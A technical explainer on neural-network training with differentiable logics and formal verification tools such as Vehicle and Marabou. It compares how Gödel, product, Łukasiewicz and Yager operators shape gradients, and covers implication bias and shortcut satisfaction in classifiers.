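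Two other experiments used constraints to make up for missing labels. On CIFAR-100, the network had labels for 20% of the data and the constraint on groups of classes for another 60%. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%, and the share of test images that met the constraint rose from 74.8% to 90.9%. In the second experiment, a network learned to compute the shortest distance from one node to every other node in random graphs with 15 nodes. Its training used no correct answers, only rules such as "a node is at most one step farther away than its neighbour". Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers and 0.668 for always answering 1.

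The graph result is more impressive because the network learned most of the task from the rules alone. However, the rules for shortest distances almost define the answer, which few safety requirements do.

### From small cubes to general boxes

Most of this research lets every pixel change by up to ε, so the allowed inputs form a cube around each training image. This shape suits images better than other data. A cube around the numerical representation of a sentence may contain no other valid sentence. The inputs to an aircraft controller are distances, angles and speeds, each with its own range.

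The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues covers requirements of the form "for all x, if P(x), then Q(f(x))", where P describes the inputs and Q the outputs of the network f. It translates P into a box, with a lower and upper limit for each input, and Q into a loss, using whichever differentiable logic the user picks. The box can surround one data point or cover a fixed part of the input space chosen independently of the data. The attack works as before, except that it moves each input back within that input's limits. Users write Q with generic operations for "and", "or" and "less than or equal", so they can change the logic without rewriting the requirement.

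One example comes from the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which gives worse actions higher scores. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away, one's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the other's is at most 60, then "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores. The condition sets two lower limits and one upper limit, and the remaining inputs keep their full range. The paper's formula for this box of inputs mistakenly lists the 60 as a lower limit. The requirement on the scores is an "or" of four comparisons, because at least one of the other four actions must score higher than "clear of conflict".

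Under DL2, an "or" with many alternatives can produce a very small loss. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 2.0 and the others score 1.9, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0. Multiplying the gaps gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.01, although the closest alternative misses by 0.1. Gaps above 1 would increase the product instead, so the size of the loss depends partly on the units of the scores.

The framework defines the region for "P₁ and P₂" as the overlap of two regions, for "P₁ or P₂" as their union, and for "not P" as everything outside P. The software stores one pair of limits per input, so it can represent only a single box. The overlap of two boxes is always a box, but their union or the region outside a box may not be. For an "or", a user can get around this by writing two requirements, "if P₁, then Q" and "if P₂, then Q", which together are equivalent to "if P₁ or P₂, then Q".

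A more serious limit is that boxes cannot exactly represent conditions that link several inputs. The framework's main case study is a controller for a small gliding drone that should follow the line y = −x. Whether the drone is above this line depends on both coordinates, so Flinkow and colleagues had to replace the original conditions with boxes. They mention convex hulls as a more precise alternative that would take a lot of computation.

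### One specification for several tools

An engineer who has trained a network for a requirement also needs to give that requirement to a verifier, and perhaps to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a human-written mathematical proof. According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), people usually write the requirement three times, once for each tool, and judge informally whether the versions agree. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found mismatches between training and verification objectives even for simple robustness properties. In the verifiers' standard format, a property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines, and the user has to negate it by hand.

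Vehicle is a language in which the user writes a requirement once, and its compiler translates it into a training loss, queries for a verifier and code for a proof assistant. A specification declares a network only by its inputs and outputs, and the user supplies the network later. Types include sizes, so "Tensor Real [5]" is a list of exactly five real numbers. If a specification refers to a sixth, the compiler reports the error before training starts.

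Daggitt and colleagues use a car on a straight road in a changing cross-wind. The edges of the road are 3 metres from its centre, and the position sensor can be off by 0.25, so a car on the road gets readings between −3.25 and 3.25. The network receives the current and previous readings and outputs a change in sideways velocity. In outline, the specification says:

- **Network:** controller, from two real numbers to one
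- **Normalise:** add 4 to each reading and divide by 8
- **Safe input:** both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25
- **Safe output:** controller(normalised readings) + 2 × current − previous lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25
- **Property:** for all readings, safe input → safe output

To produce a loss, the compiler first separates the conditions on the readings from the condition on the network. The conditions on the readings become the region to search, here a square with sides of 6.5. The condition on the network becomes a formula, which the compiler translates with the chosen logic. Under DL2, if v stands for the sum in the "safe output" line, the loss at one pair of readings is

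max(−1.25 − v, 0) + max(v − 1.25, 0)

apart from the extra ξ when v falls exactly on a limit. For a current reading of 1, a previous reading of 0.5 and a network output of 0.2, v is 0.2 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.7 and the loss is 0.45. The allowed outputs for these readings lie between −2.75 and −0.25, so training pushes the output down, and the car steers back towards the centre. "For all" again requires a search of the square for bad points.

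Vehicle's users see little of this process. According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, each property becomes a function that takes the network as its argument and returns a loss, for use with PyTorch or TensorFlow. The 2025 paper lists five logics: DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. The manual's example selects another option, "Vehicle", but the default is DL2.

### Giving a comparison a truth degree

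Choosing one of the fuzzy logics raises a question that DL2 avoids. Fuzzy logics combine truth degrees, but they usually have no rule for assigning a degree to "2.3 ≤ 2.0". Ślusarz and colleagues therefore added comparison operators. Their table of operators uses the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, which would give "5 ≤ 3" a degree of about 0.04. Their worked example gives it 0.75, which fits a different formula that divides the difference by the sum: 1 − (5 − 3)/(5 + 3). In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow and colleagues adapt the ratio so that it accepts any two real numbers that are not both 0:

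degree of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

This saves them a separate step to map the two numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The formula also measures violations relative to the size of the numbers, which they consider intuitively desirable. It treats "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" as equally false, whereas DL2 gives the second a loss 1,000 times as large.

| Comparison | DL2 loss | Fuzzy degree |
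|---|---|---|
| 2.3 ≤ 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.930 |
| 102.3 ≤ 102.0 | 0.3 | 0.999 |
| 21 ≤ 20 | 1 | 0.976 |
| 21,000 ≤ 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.976 |
| 0.1 ≤ −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first row is the classifier from before. Its other comparison, 1.5 ≤ 2.0, has degree 1, so every t-norm gives the whole requirement a degree of 0.93, even though the network picks the wrong class. The second row adds 100 to each score. This doesn't change the probabilities of a softmax classifier, but the violation almost disappears from the fuzzy loss. The last row has the opposite problem. Whenever x is positive and y is negative, the fraction is exactly 1, so the degree is 0 and its slope is zero, however small the violation is.

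These last two problems matter less in the experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, because their networks output probabilities, which are never negative and can't all increase together. They would matter for raw scores or for the car's velocity. The choice of comparison can therefore make the gradient vanish before any t-norm is applied. It also affects negation. If "5 ≤ 3" has degree 0.75, then "not (5 ≤ 3)", which is true, has degree 0.25.

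### The embedding gap

The car's specification is in metres, but the network never sees metres. It sees readings after normalisation, which runs from 0 to 1 as the reading runs from −4 to 4. Daggitt and colleagues use the name "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's raw numbers with proofs about the quantities they stand for. A complete safety proof for the car needs three parts:

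1. Any controller that meets the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a matching condition on its raw numbers also meets the condition in metres, once normalisation is included.
3. This particular network meets the condition on its raw numbers.

Proof assistants work well for the first part and verifiers for the third, but neither suits the second. Verifiers can't analyze arbitrary conversion code, and a proof assistant's user would have to write out the raw condition by hand, which can involve tens of thousands of inputs for an image network.

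Vehicle derives the raw condition automatically. For the car, the limits −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the normalised readings and y is the output, the current reading is 8x₀ − 4 and the previous one 8x₁ − 4, so the requirement on v becomes

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

The compiler turns this into two queries for Marabou, a neural network verifier. Marabou searches for an input where the expression is 2.75 or less in one query, and 5.25 or more in the other. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. Mistakes are easier to spot in the original specification because a reader can make sense of "3.25 metres from the centre" but would struggle to check 0.90625.

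Vehicle can only verify what Marabou can. It rejects conditions that multiply variables together or alternate "for all" and "there exists", and it reports which part of the specification caused the problem.

### Proof assistants and the work of 2026

The 2025 version of Vehicle exported specifications to the proof assistant Agda. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues add Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They prove in all four that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor error stays within its limit. The proof covers the whole journey, however long, whereas automatic tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period. In Rocq, they also prove the safety of a medical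 device whose state changes continuously and whose controller is a neural network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, uses one specification for both Marabou and Rocq. Facts about a patient that the network does not receive are supplied as parameters when the specification is compiled, so the same specification works for every patient.

The network stays outside the proof assistant. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside one supported only 3 kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in PyTorch, and scaled poorly. The exported code declares that a controller exists and checks with Vehicle that the verifier has proved the property. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

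In this arrangement, the proof assistant relies on Vehicle being correct. To reduce the risk of error, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations to losses and to verifier queries are sound, and that the resulting losses and queries are logically equivalent in a general sense. This rules out the mismatch that comes from writing a requirement twice, but they note that a network trained on the loss may still violate the specification.

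Vehicle also assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers, but in practice they round every result, sometimes to as few as 4 bits. Researchers have shown that this rounding can make a verifier's proof wrong for the network that runs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe the best way to handle this as an open problem.

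## How does the choice of t-norm change the gradients of "and", "or" and "for all"?

A Vehicle user can switch between Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager operators without rewriting the specification. The switch changes which of the network's outputs training corrects, and how strongly. For each output, training computes a partial derivative, which measures how fast the formula's truth degree rises if that output rises and the others stay fixed. An output with a derivative of 0.1 gets a tenth of the correction that an output with a derivative of 1 gets, and an output with a derivative of 0 gets none. Van Krieken and colleagues calculated these derivatives for a large collection of operators.

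### Slopes of "and" and "or"

The product "and", a × b, has slope b in a. The Gödel "and", min(a, b), equals a when a is the smaller input, so its slope in a is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The Łukasiewicz "and", max(a + b − 1, 0), has slope 1 in each input when a + b exceeds 1 and is constant at 0 otherwise.

For the Yager t-norm, let D = ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), the distance from (a, b) to (1, 1). The Yager "and" is max(1 − D, 0), and the chain rule gives the slope in the table. For "or", let E = (a^p + b^p)^(1/p), the distance from (a, b) to (0, 0).

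"Or" is defined as 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). When we differentiate this with respect to either input, two minus signs cancel, so the slope of "or" at (a, b) is the slope of "and" at (1 − a, 1 − b).

| | Slope of "a and b" in a | Slope of "a or b" in a |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Product | b | 1 − b |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |
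| Yager | ((1 − a)/D)^(p−1) if D < 1, 0 if D > 1 | (a/E)^(p−1) if E < 1, 0 if E > 1 |

The next table gives these slopes for two images. For the first, the running example, the network outputs 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "octagonal". For the second, it outputs 0.4 and 0.5. Each pair in the table lists the slope for "red" first and "octagonal" second.

| | "and" at (0.7, 0.6) | "and" at (0.4, 0.5) | "or" at (0.7, 0.6) | "or" at (0.4, 0.5) |
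|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Product | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Łukasiewicz | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Yager, p = 2 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.77, 0.64) | (0.76, 0.65) | (0.62, 0.78) |

With the Gödel "and", training on the first image raises only "octagonal", the weaker output, until it overtakes "red". Training then switches to "red". Raising the stronger output wouldn't change the degree of the "and". Flinkow and colleagues point out that "0.1 and 0.9" gets the same Gödel degree as "0.1 and 0.2".

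The product "and" raises both outputs and gives the lower one the larger slope, because each output's slope equals the other's degree. When both degrees are low, so are both slopes. At (0.1, 0.1) each slope is only 0.1, although this image needs more correction than the other two. Van Krieken and colleagues say this is not a sensible way to learn. The problem is worse in longer conjunctions, since with ten parts at 0.5 each, every slope is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

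The weak gradient of the product "and" is less of a problem if the loss is minus the logarithm of the degree, rather than one minus the degree. The slopes are then divided by a × b and become 1/a and 1/b, so at (0.1, 0.1) they are 10 instead of 0.1. The problem remains mainly when the "and" is inside another connective, where the logarithm doesn't apply to it directly.

The Łukasiewicz "and" fully corrects both outputs for the first image, which is mostly right, and doesn't correct the second image at all, which is the opposite of what a teacher would do. Yager with p = 2 is gentler. D is then the straight-line distance to (1, 1), and the correction points at that corner. But the correction also becomes zero once D exceeds 1, as it does at (0.2, 0.3).

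For the product "or", the slope with respect to a is 1 − b, so a gets a larger gradient the less true b is. The more likely option therefore gets the larger gradient. The Łukasiewicz "or" gives no gradient at (0.7, 0.6) because the two values add up to more than 1, even though neither is close to certain.

The same gradients apply when a formula forbids a combination. To satisfy "not both a stop sign and a give-way sign", training has to lower the truth value of an "and". With Gödel operators, it lowers only the probability of the less likely class, which is usually the right one to lower.

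DL2 adds the violations of the parts in an "and". This works like the Łukasiewicz operator without its cap, so each violated part keeps its full slope however badly the others fail. For "or", DL2 multiplies the violations, so each option's slope equals the other's remaining violation, much like the slope 1 − b in the product family.

### Vanishing gradients and single-passing operators

An operator has a vanishing gradient if its derivative is zero over a whole region, not just at isolated points. Isolated zeros are harmless. For example, the product "or" turns "a or not a" into 1 − a + a², whose derivative is zero only at a = 0.5, so the slightest disturbance moves a off that point and training continues. The Łukasiewicz "and", by contrast, has a zero derivative for half of all pairs of truth values, and the Yager "and" with p = 2 has one for about 21%.

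A single-passing operator has a nonzero derivative for at most one of its inputs. Minimum and maximum are both single-passing, and van Krieken and colleagues prove that any composition of single-passing operators is too. The outer operator passes its gradient to at most one input, and if that input comes from another single-passing operator, the same happens there, so the gradient reaches at most one of the network's outputs. For example, if minimum is used for both "and" and "for all" in "every sign in the batch is red and octagonal", the network computes 200 outputs for a batch of 100 images, and at most one of them receives a gradient.

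The advantage is that every slope along the path of the one nonzero gradient is 1 or −1, so the gradient keeps its full size in a deeply nested formula, unlike a gradient that passes through many products.

Papers define "vanishing" differently. Van Krieken and colleagues count the product as nonvanishing because its slopes are exactly zero only at the edges. *sLTN* also counts slopes close to zero as vanishing, and gives the product as its example. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), which compares fuzzy and probabilistic logics in one system, lists Gödel as vanishing alongside Łukasiewicz. That label fits each input taken separately, since its slope is zero on half of all pairs, but one of the two inputs to a Gödel "and" always has a nonzero slope.

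A network can still learn when its logical loss is flat. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* finds that using logic in the loss largely avoids the problem, because the network's direct predictions still provide a learning signal. The outputs also share weights, so correcting "octagonal" changes "red" to some extent. But on unlabelled images, which are often the ones people add rules for, the rule is the only source of correction.

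### A gradient that flips back and forth

Single-passing operators can also make training go round in circles. Van Krieken and colleagues use the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c)

with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. As an illustration, a could be "stop sign", b "give-way sign" and c "octagonal". The formula then requires the sign to be one of the two types, and to be octagonal if it is a stop sign.

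The Gödel degree is the smaller of max(a, b) and max(1 − a, c). At the start these are 0.4 and 0.6, so the degree equals the first part, which is a, and training raises a. With steps of 0.04, a goes from 0.40 to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.52. Now the two parts are 0.52 and 0.48, so the degree equals the second part, which is 1 − a, and training lowers a to 0.48. There the first part is smaller again, and training raises a back to 0.52.

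This continues indefinitely. Raising b or c above 0.5 would make a solution possible, but neither receives a gradient, because a is always larger than b and 1 − a is always larger than c. With a cut-off of 0.5, the formula is false on both sides of the flip. When a is 0.48, the sign is neither type, and when a is 0.52, it is a stop sign that isn't octagonal.

With the other families, training escapes this starting point. With the product operators, the slopes for a, b and c are about 0.04, 0.38 and 0.21, so training mostly raises "give-way sign". With the Łukasiewicz operators, they are 0, 1 and 1. Small steps then bring the formula to degree 1 at roughly a = 0.43, b = 0.57 and c = 0.43, and these values also satisfy the crisp formula.

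Van Krieken and colleagues found that training with Gödel operators reaches an optimum of this formula from 88.8% of random starting points. A short calculation predicts 87.5%. Training gets trapped if b and c both start below 0.5, b starts below a, and c starts below 1 − a, which is true of an eighth of all starting points. The observed rate is probably slightly higher because steps of finite size let training escape from a few starting points near the edge of the trap.

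Their figure of 83.5% for Łukasiewicz comes from another formula, (a and b) or (c and not a), so it doesn't show that Gödel is better by five points. Gödel operators always succeed on this second formula. Łukasiewicz fails when a + b is below 1 and c is below a, because both conjunctions are then 0 and have zero gradient. A sixth of the starting points meet this condition, and they account for almost all the failures. On the first formula, the Łukasiewicz degree has no flat regions or local maxima below 1, so small enough steps succeed from almost any starting point. Each family therefore does better on one of the two formulas, and a ranking based on only one would be misleading.

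Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, show that the flipping is typical of Gödel logic. They work with the network's raw scores, where positive means true and negative means false. They prove that, for a formula made of clauses joined with "and", each step changes a single variable, which belongs to a clause that is currently false. Some classical solvers for logic puzzles work similarly, flipping one variable at a time, and get stuck for similar reasons.

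Their remedy is to add random noise to the scores at every step, so that a different variable sometimes determines the result. They tested it on a family of random puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a long list of clauses. Plain Gödel succeeded in 0.9% of runs and the product in 2.9%, while Gödel with uniformly distributed noise succeeded in 74.5%. The test used no neural network, so it isolates how well each logic's gradients find a solution.

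### "For all" over many instances

A "for all" built from a t-norm is an "and" over all n instances, so it has these same slopes, and their problems get worse as n grows. In the table, xᵢ is the truth degree of instance i. Logic Tensor Networks use the generalised mean error as their "for all", and M = ((1/n) × Σ (1 − xⱼ)^p)^(1/p) is its average error.

| Aggregator | Slope for xᵢ |
|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | 1 for the lowest degree, 0 for all others |
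| Product | the product of all the other degrees |
| Log-product | 1/xᵢ |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if the degrees add up to more than n − 1, otherwise 0 |
| Generalised mean error | (1/n) × ((1 − xᵢ)/M)^(p−1) |

Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, there is a gradient only if the shortfalls, the amounts by which the degrees fall below 1, add up to less than 1. For two instances, the possible pairs of shortfalls fill a square, and the pairs that add up to less than 1 form a triangle with half its area. For three, the possible triples fill a cube, and those that add up to less than 1 form a corner with a sixth of its volume.

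Each further instance divides the fraction by n. To see why, fix the last shortfall at z. The others must then add up to less than 1 − z, which shrinks their corner by a factor of (1 − z)^(n−1). The average of this factor over all z from 0 to 1 is 1/n. The gradient is therefore nonzero on only 1/n! of the input space, as van Krieken and colleagues prove by a different route. Yager with p = 2 replaces the flat-sided corner with a piece of a ball, which is larger but also shrinks quickly:

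| Instances | Łukasiewicz, share with a gradient | Yager with p = 2, share with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78.5% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.00003%, or 1 in 3,628,800 | 0.25% |

These shares would apply if all combinations of degrees were equally likely, but a trained network's outputs are not spread evenly. In practice, the average degree is a more useful guide. It must exceed 0.9 for ten instances, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand before there is any gradient. A Łukasiewicz "for all" can therefore improve a network that almost satisfies the rule, but it can't get training started.

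Daniele and van Krieken's puzzles show the effect. In their simplest set, each puzzle has 91 clauses, and each clause is an "or" of three parts. The Łukasiewicz t-norm solved none of the set's 1,000 puzzles. If the starting degrees were spread evenly, the clauses' shortfalls would add up to about 3.8 on average, but the total needs to be below 1.

The same limits apply to rules about time. *Time to Reason* (2026) trains networks on rules about sequences, where "always" is a t-norm applied over every step. With Gödel operators, one step gets the whole gradient, and the result depends heavily on which step it is. With Łukasiewicz operators, a long sequence almost never gets any gradient.

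The Łukasiewicz "there exists" is flat on the same share of inputs, because it stops rising once the degrees add up to 1. Ten images with a degree of 0.1 each make "some image shows a stop sign" fully true, so training stops even though no single image is likely to show one. Van Krieken and colleagues consider vanishing gradients less serious for "there exists" in general, since one true instance is enough to make it true.

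If we remove the cap from the Yager aggregator and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, we get the generalised mean error, which has a gradient unless every degree is already 1. At p = 1, every instance has slope 1/n under both "for all" and "there exists", so "all signs are red" and "some sign is red" give the same gradients. Larger values of p fix this by giving the largest slopes to the lowest degrees under "for all" and to the highest degrees under "there exists".

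### Why log-product amounts to cross-entropy

The log-product, the sum of the logarithms of the degrees, is largest at the same point as the plain product but has different gradients. In the plain product, one instance with a degree near 0 removes almost all the gradient from the others, whereas the log-product's gradient for xᵢ is 1/xᵢ, whatever the other degrees are.

The negative of the log-product is the sum of −log xᵢ, which is the cross-entropy when the right answer for every instance is "true". For the rule "every photograph labelled as a stop sign shows something red", this is the loss that training would use if someone had labelled all those photographs "red".

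The logarithm also compensates for the network's last layer, which usually turns a raw score into an output x through a sigmoid. This curve flattens near 0 and 1 and has slope x × (1 − x). The logarithm multiplies that slope by 1/x, leaving 1 − x, so a badly wrong output of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.99 with respect to its raw score. Under the minimum, whose slope in x is 1, that gradient is only 0.0099. The "strong" Gödel gradient is therefore weak where the network is confidently wrong, unless the logic works on raw scores, as it does for Daniele and van Krieken.

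Gödel logic has no equivalent to this sum of penalties. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* explains that min(x, x) = x, so repeating a statement adds no penalty, whereas any sum would count its penalty twice.

### Genuine exceptions

Many rules have exceptions. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven covered in red paint. For the stop-sign rule, an exception could be a sign painted blue. Suppose a batch has ten photographs labelled as stop signs, and the network outputs 0.95 for "red" on nine of them and, correctly, 0.1 on the blue one.

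| Aggregator | Slope, each red sign | Slope, blue sign | Blue sign's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Product | 0.066 | 0.63 | 51% |
| Log-product | 1.05 | 10 | 51% |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | no gradient |
| Generalised mean error, p = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Generalised mean error, p = 2 | 0.017 | 0.31 | 67% |
| Generalised mean error, p = 6 | almost 0 | 0.68 | almost 100% |

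With the minimum, only the blue sign gets a gradient, and it pushes the network to call that sign red. The Łukasiewicz t-norm avoids this mistake, but the network learns nothing from the batch. The blue sign falls short of full truth by 0.9 and the nine red signs by 0.45 in total, and the gradient is zero when the combined shortfall exceeds 1.

Van Krieken and colleagues find log-product promising, partly because it can "handle outliers". It does this by pushing the lowest degrees hardest, which helps if they are mistakes but does harm if they are exceptions. Under log-product, the blue sign acts like a photograph with a wrong label. The other nine photographs still get their own corrections, which they would not get under the minimum, and with enough ordinary examples these corrections can outweigh the blue sign's.

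Exceptions and errors both appear as low degrees of truth, so no aggregator can distinguish them. A user who expects many exceptions can set p close to 1, so that the blue sign counts no more than any other photograph. But then a red sign that the network wrongly classifies as blue gets no extra weight.

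## Why is "if ... then" hard to train on?

To make "red and octagonal" truer, training has to raise at least one of the two outputs, but a violated "if ... then" can be fixed by either raising the conclusion or lowering the condition. Suppose the network is confident that a photograph shows a stop sign but doubts that the sign is red and octagonal. Training can raise "red and octagonal", which is the numerical version of modus ponens (the condition is true, so the conclusion must be true). Training can also lower "stop sign", which corresponds to modus tollens (the conclusion is false, so the condition must be false).

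Both repairs make the rule truer, and the rule alone doesn't determine which one is right. Van Krieken and colleagues add that both outputs may be wrong, or the object may be an exception to the rule. In practice, how training divides the correction between the two outputs depends on the formula used for the implication.

### The slopes of five implications

Let a be the degree of the condition and c the degree of the conclusion.

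- **Kleene–Dienes**, max(1 − a, c), equals the larger of its two parts. If c is larger, the slope is 1 in c and 0 in a. If 1 − a is larger, the slope is −1 in a and 0 in c.
- **Reichenbach**, 1 − a + a·c, has slope −1 + c = −(1 − c) in a, and slope a in c.
- **Łukasiewicz**, min(1 − a + c, 1), has slopes −1 in a and 1 in c while a is greater than c. Otherwise it is constant at 1.
- **Gödel** equals c while a is greater than c, so its slopes are 0 in a and 1 in c. Otherwise it is constant at 1.
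- **Goguen** equals c/a while a is greater than c, so its slopes are −c/a² in a and 1/a in c. Otherwise it is constant at 1.

The table gives these slopes for the running example, where the condition has degree 0.9 and the conclusion has the degree that each family assigns to "red and octagonal".

| Implication | Conclusion | Slope in the condition | Slope in the conclusion | Conclusion's share of the correction |
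|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Reichenbach | 0.42 | −0.58 | 0.9 | 61% |
| Goguen | 0.42 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 68% |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |

With the Reichenbach implication, the slopes for the network's three outputs are 0.54 for "red", 0.63 for "octagonal" and −0.58 for "stop". A gradient step therefore raises the network's confidence that the sign is red and that it is octagonal, and lowers its confidence that it is a stop sign.

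The Reichenbach slopes follow the two rules of inference closely. Training raises the conclusion more strongly the truer the condition is, and lowers the condition more strongly the falser the conclusion is. This causes a problem when the network's outputs for both are close to 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" under the rule that all ravens are black. If training follows the slopes until the rule is fully true, it ends with "black" at 1 and "raven" at about 0.3. Training raised "black" because the bird was probably a raven according to the network's first output, but according to its final output the bird is probably not a raven.

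### Gödel, Goguen and the flat half

Training with the Gödel implication never lowers the condition, because a only determines whether the implication's value is c or 1. With a conclusion of 0.6, lowering the condition from 0.61 to 0.60 makes the rule's degree jump from 0.6 to 1, but the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent cannot find it. Training therefore cannot apply modus tollens, which would lower the condition when the conclusion is false. If the network gives an object 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", training raises "black" at full strength, although the network's outputs indicate that the object is probably neither.

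The Goguen implication has a slope of 1/a with respect to the conclusion, where a is the truth value of the condition, so the slope grows without bound as a approaches 0. For the same object, with "raven" at 0.1, the slope is 10. If "raven" were at 0.01, the slope would be 100. This reverses modus ponens, since the conclusion is increased most strongly when the condition is least likely.

The network's last layer keeps Goguen's slope finite but doesn't correct the reversal. If each degree comes from a sigmoid, the slope with respect to the conclusion's raw score is (c/a) × (1 − c), which stays below 1. With a condition of 0.1 and a conclusion of 0.05, the slope is 0.475 for Goguen and 0.005 for Reichenbach. Training with Goguen would still push a hundred times harder than training with Reichenbach to make an unlikely stop sign red.

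All R-implications, including Łukasiewicz, are constant at 1 when the condition is no higher than the conclusion, so they give no training signal for half of all pairs of degrees. Van Krieken and colleagues object that a condition of 0.499 and a conclusion of 0.5 express uncertainty, so there is probably more to learn. But such a pair already satisfies the rule, in the sense that if both sides have the same cut-off, the conclusion passes whenever the condition does. The lack of signal is a fault if the user wants the rule to help train the classifier, but not if the user only wants the rule to hold.

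### Most objects are not ravens

Few objects are ravens, and most are neither ravens nor black. If a network classifies an object as a non-black raven, it has most likely misclassified something else as a raven, so modus tollens is the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues compare this to training a classifier on data in which one class vastly outnumbers the other.

They also connect it to a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Fuzzy implications have the same oddity. If a network classifies one object as a white raven and a thousand others as black ravens, the rule gets the same degree of truth as it would if the network classified the thousand as green apples.

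Suppose that 5 of a batch of 100 street photographs show stop signs and have the outputs of the running example. The other 95 have outputs of 0.05 for "stop", 0.2 for "red" and 0.1 for "octagonal", so their conclusion has degree 0.02. With Reichenbach, each of these 95 already satisfies the rule to degree 0.951, but its slope for "stop" is −0.98, steeper than the −0.58 for a real stop sign. This is because the slope, −(1 − c), does not depend on how low the condition already is.

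If the loss averages over the batch, 91% of the total correction to conditions and conclusions lowers "stop". At the raw scores, where the sigmoid shrinks corrections to outputs near 0, the share is still about three quarters. Each of the 95 corrections is right for its own photograph, but the network uses the same weights for every photograph, so together the corrections also lower "stop" on real stop signs.

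*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) calls this tendency implication bias and demonstrates it on a toy problem. Each data point has one of four colours and one of four shapes, and a point is blue exactly when it is a circle. The network received labels for the shapes and one rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". It initially predicted the colours correctly. After training with the Reichenbach implication, it no longer classified any point as blue, because most points were neither blue nor circular and lowered the truth value of the rule's condition. With one of the two rules, it also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for them.

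By their definition, an implication is biased if, however low the condition's truth value already is, lowering it further makes the rule truer for some truth values of the conclusion. The Reichenbach, Łukasiewicz and Kleene–Dienes implications are all biased. The Gödel implication is unbiased, but only because it rules out modus tollens altogether, and van Krieken and colleagues found it the worst implication they tested. The sensible aim is therefore to limit the pressure on the condition without removing that pressure entirely.

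### Obeying the rule by never seeing a stop sign

In the extreme case, the network never detects a stop sign, so it satisfies the rule vacuously without learning anything about the colour or shape of stop signs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, give an example with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, then it is a 6. A network trained with DL2 mostly satisfied the rule by not classifying the upside-down images as nines.

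*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) adapted this test to compare several methods. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a high number in the middle column is a bad sign.

| | Accuracy on all digits | Upside-down sixes not called "9" | Sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
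| Li and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog, a probabilistic system | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |

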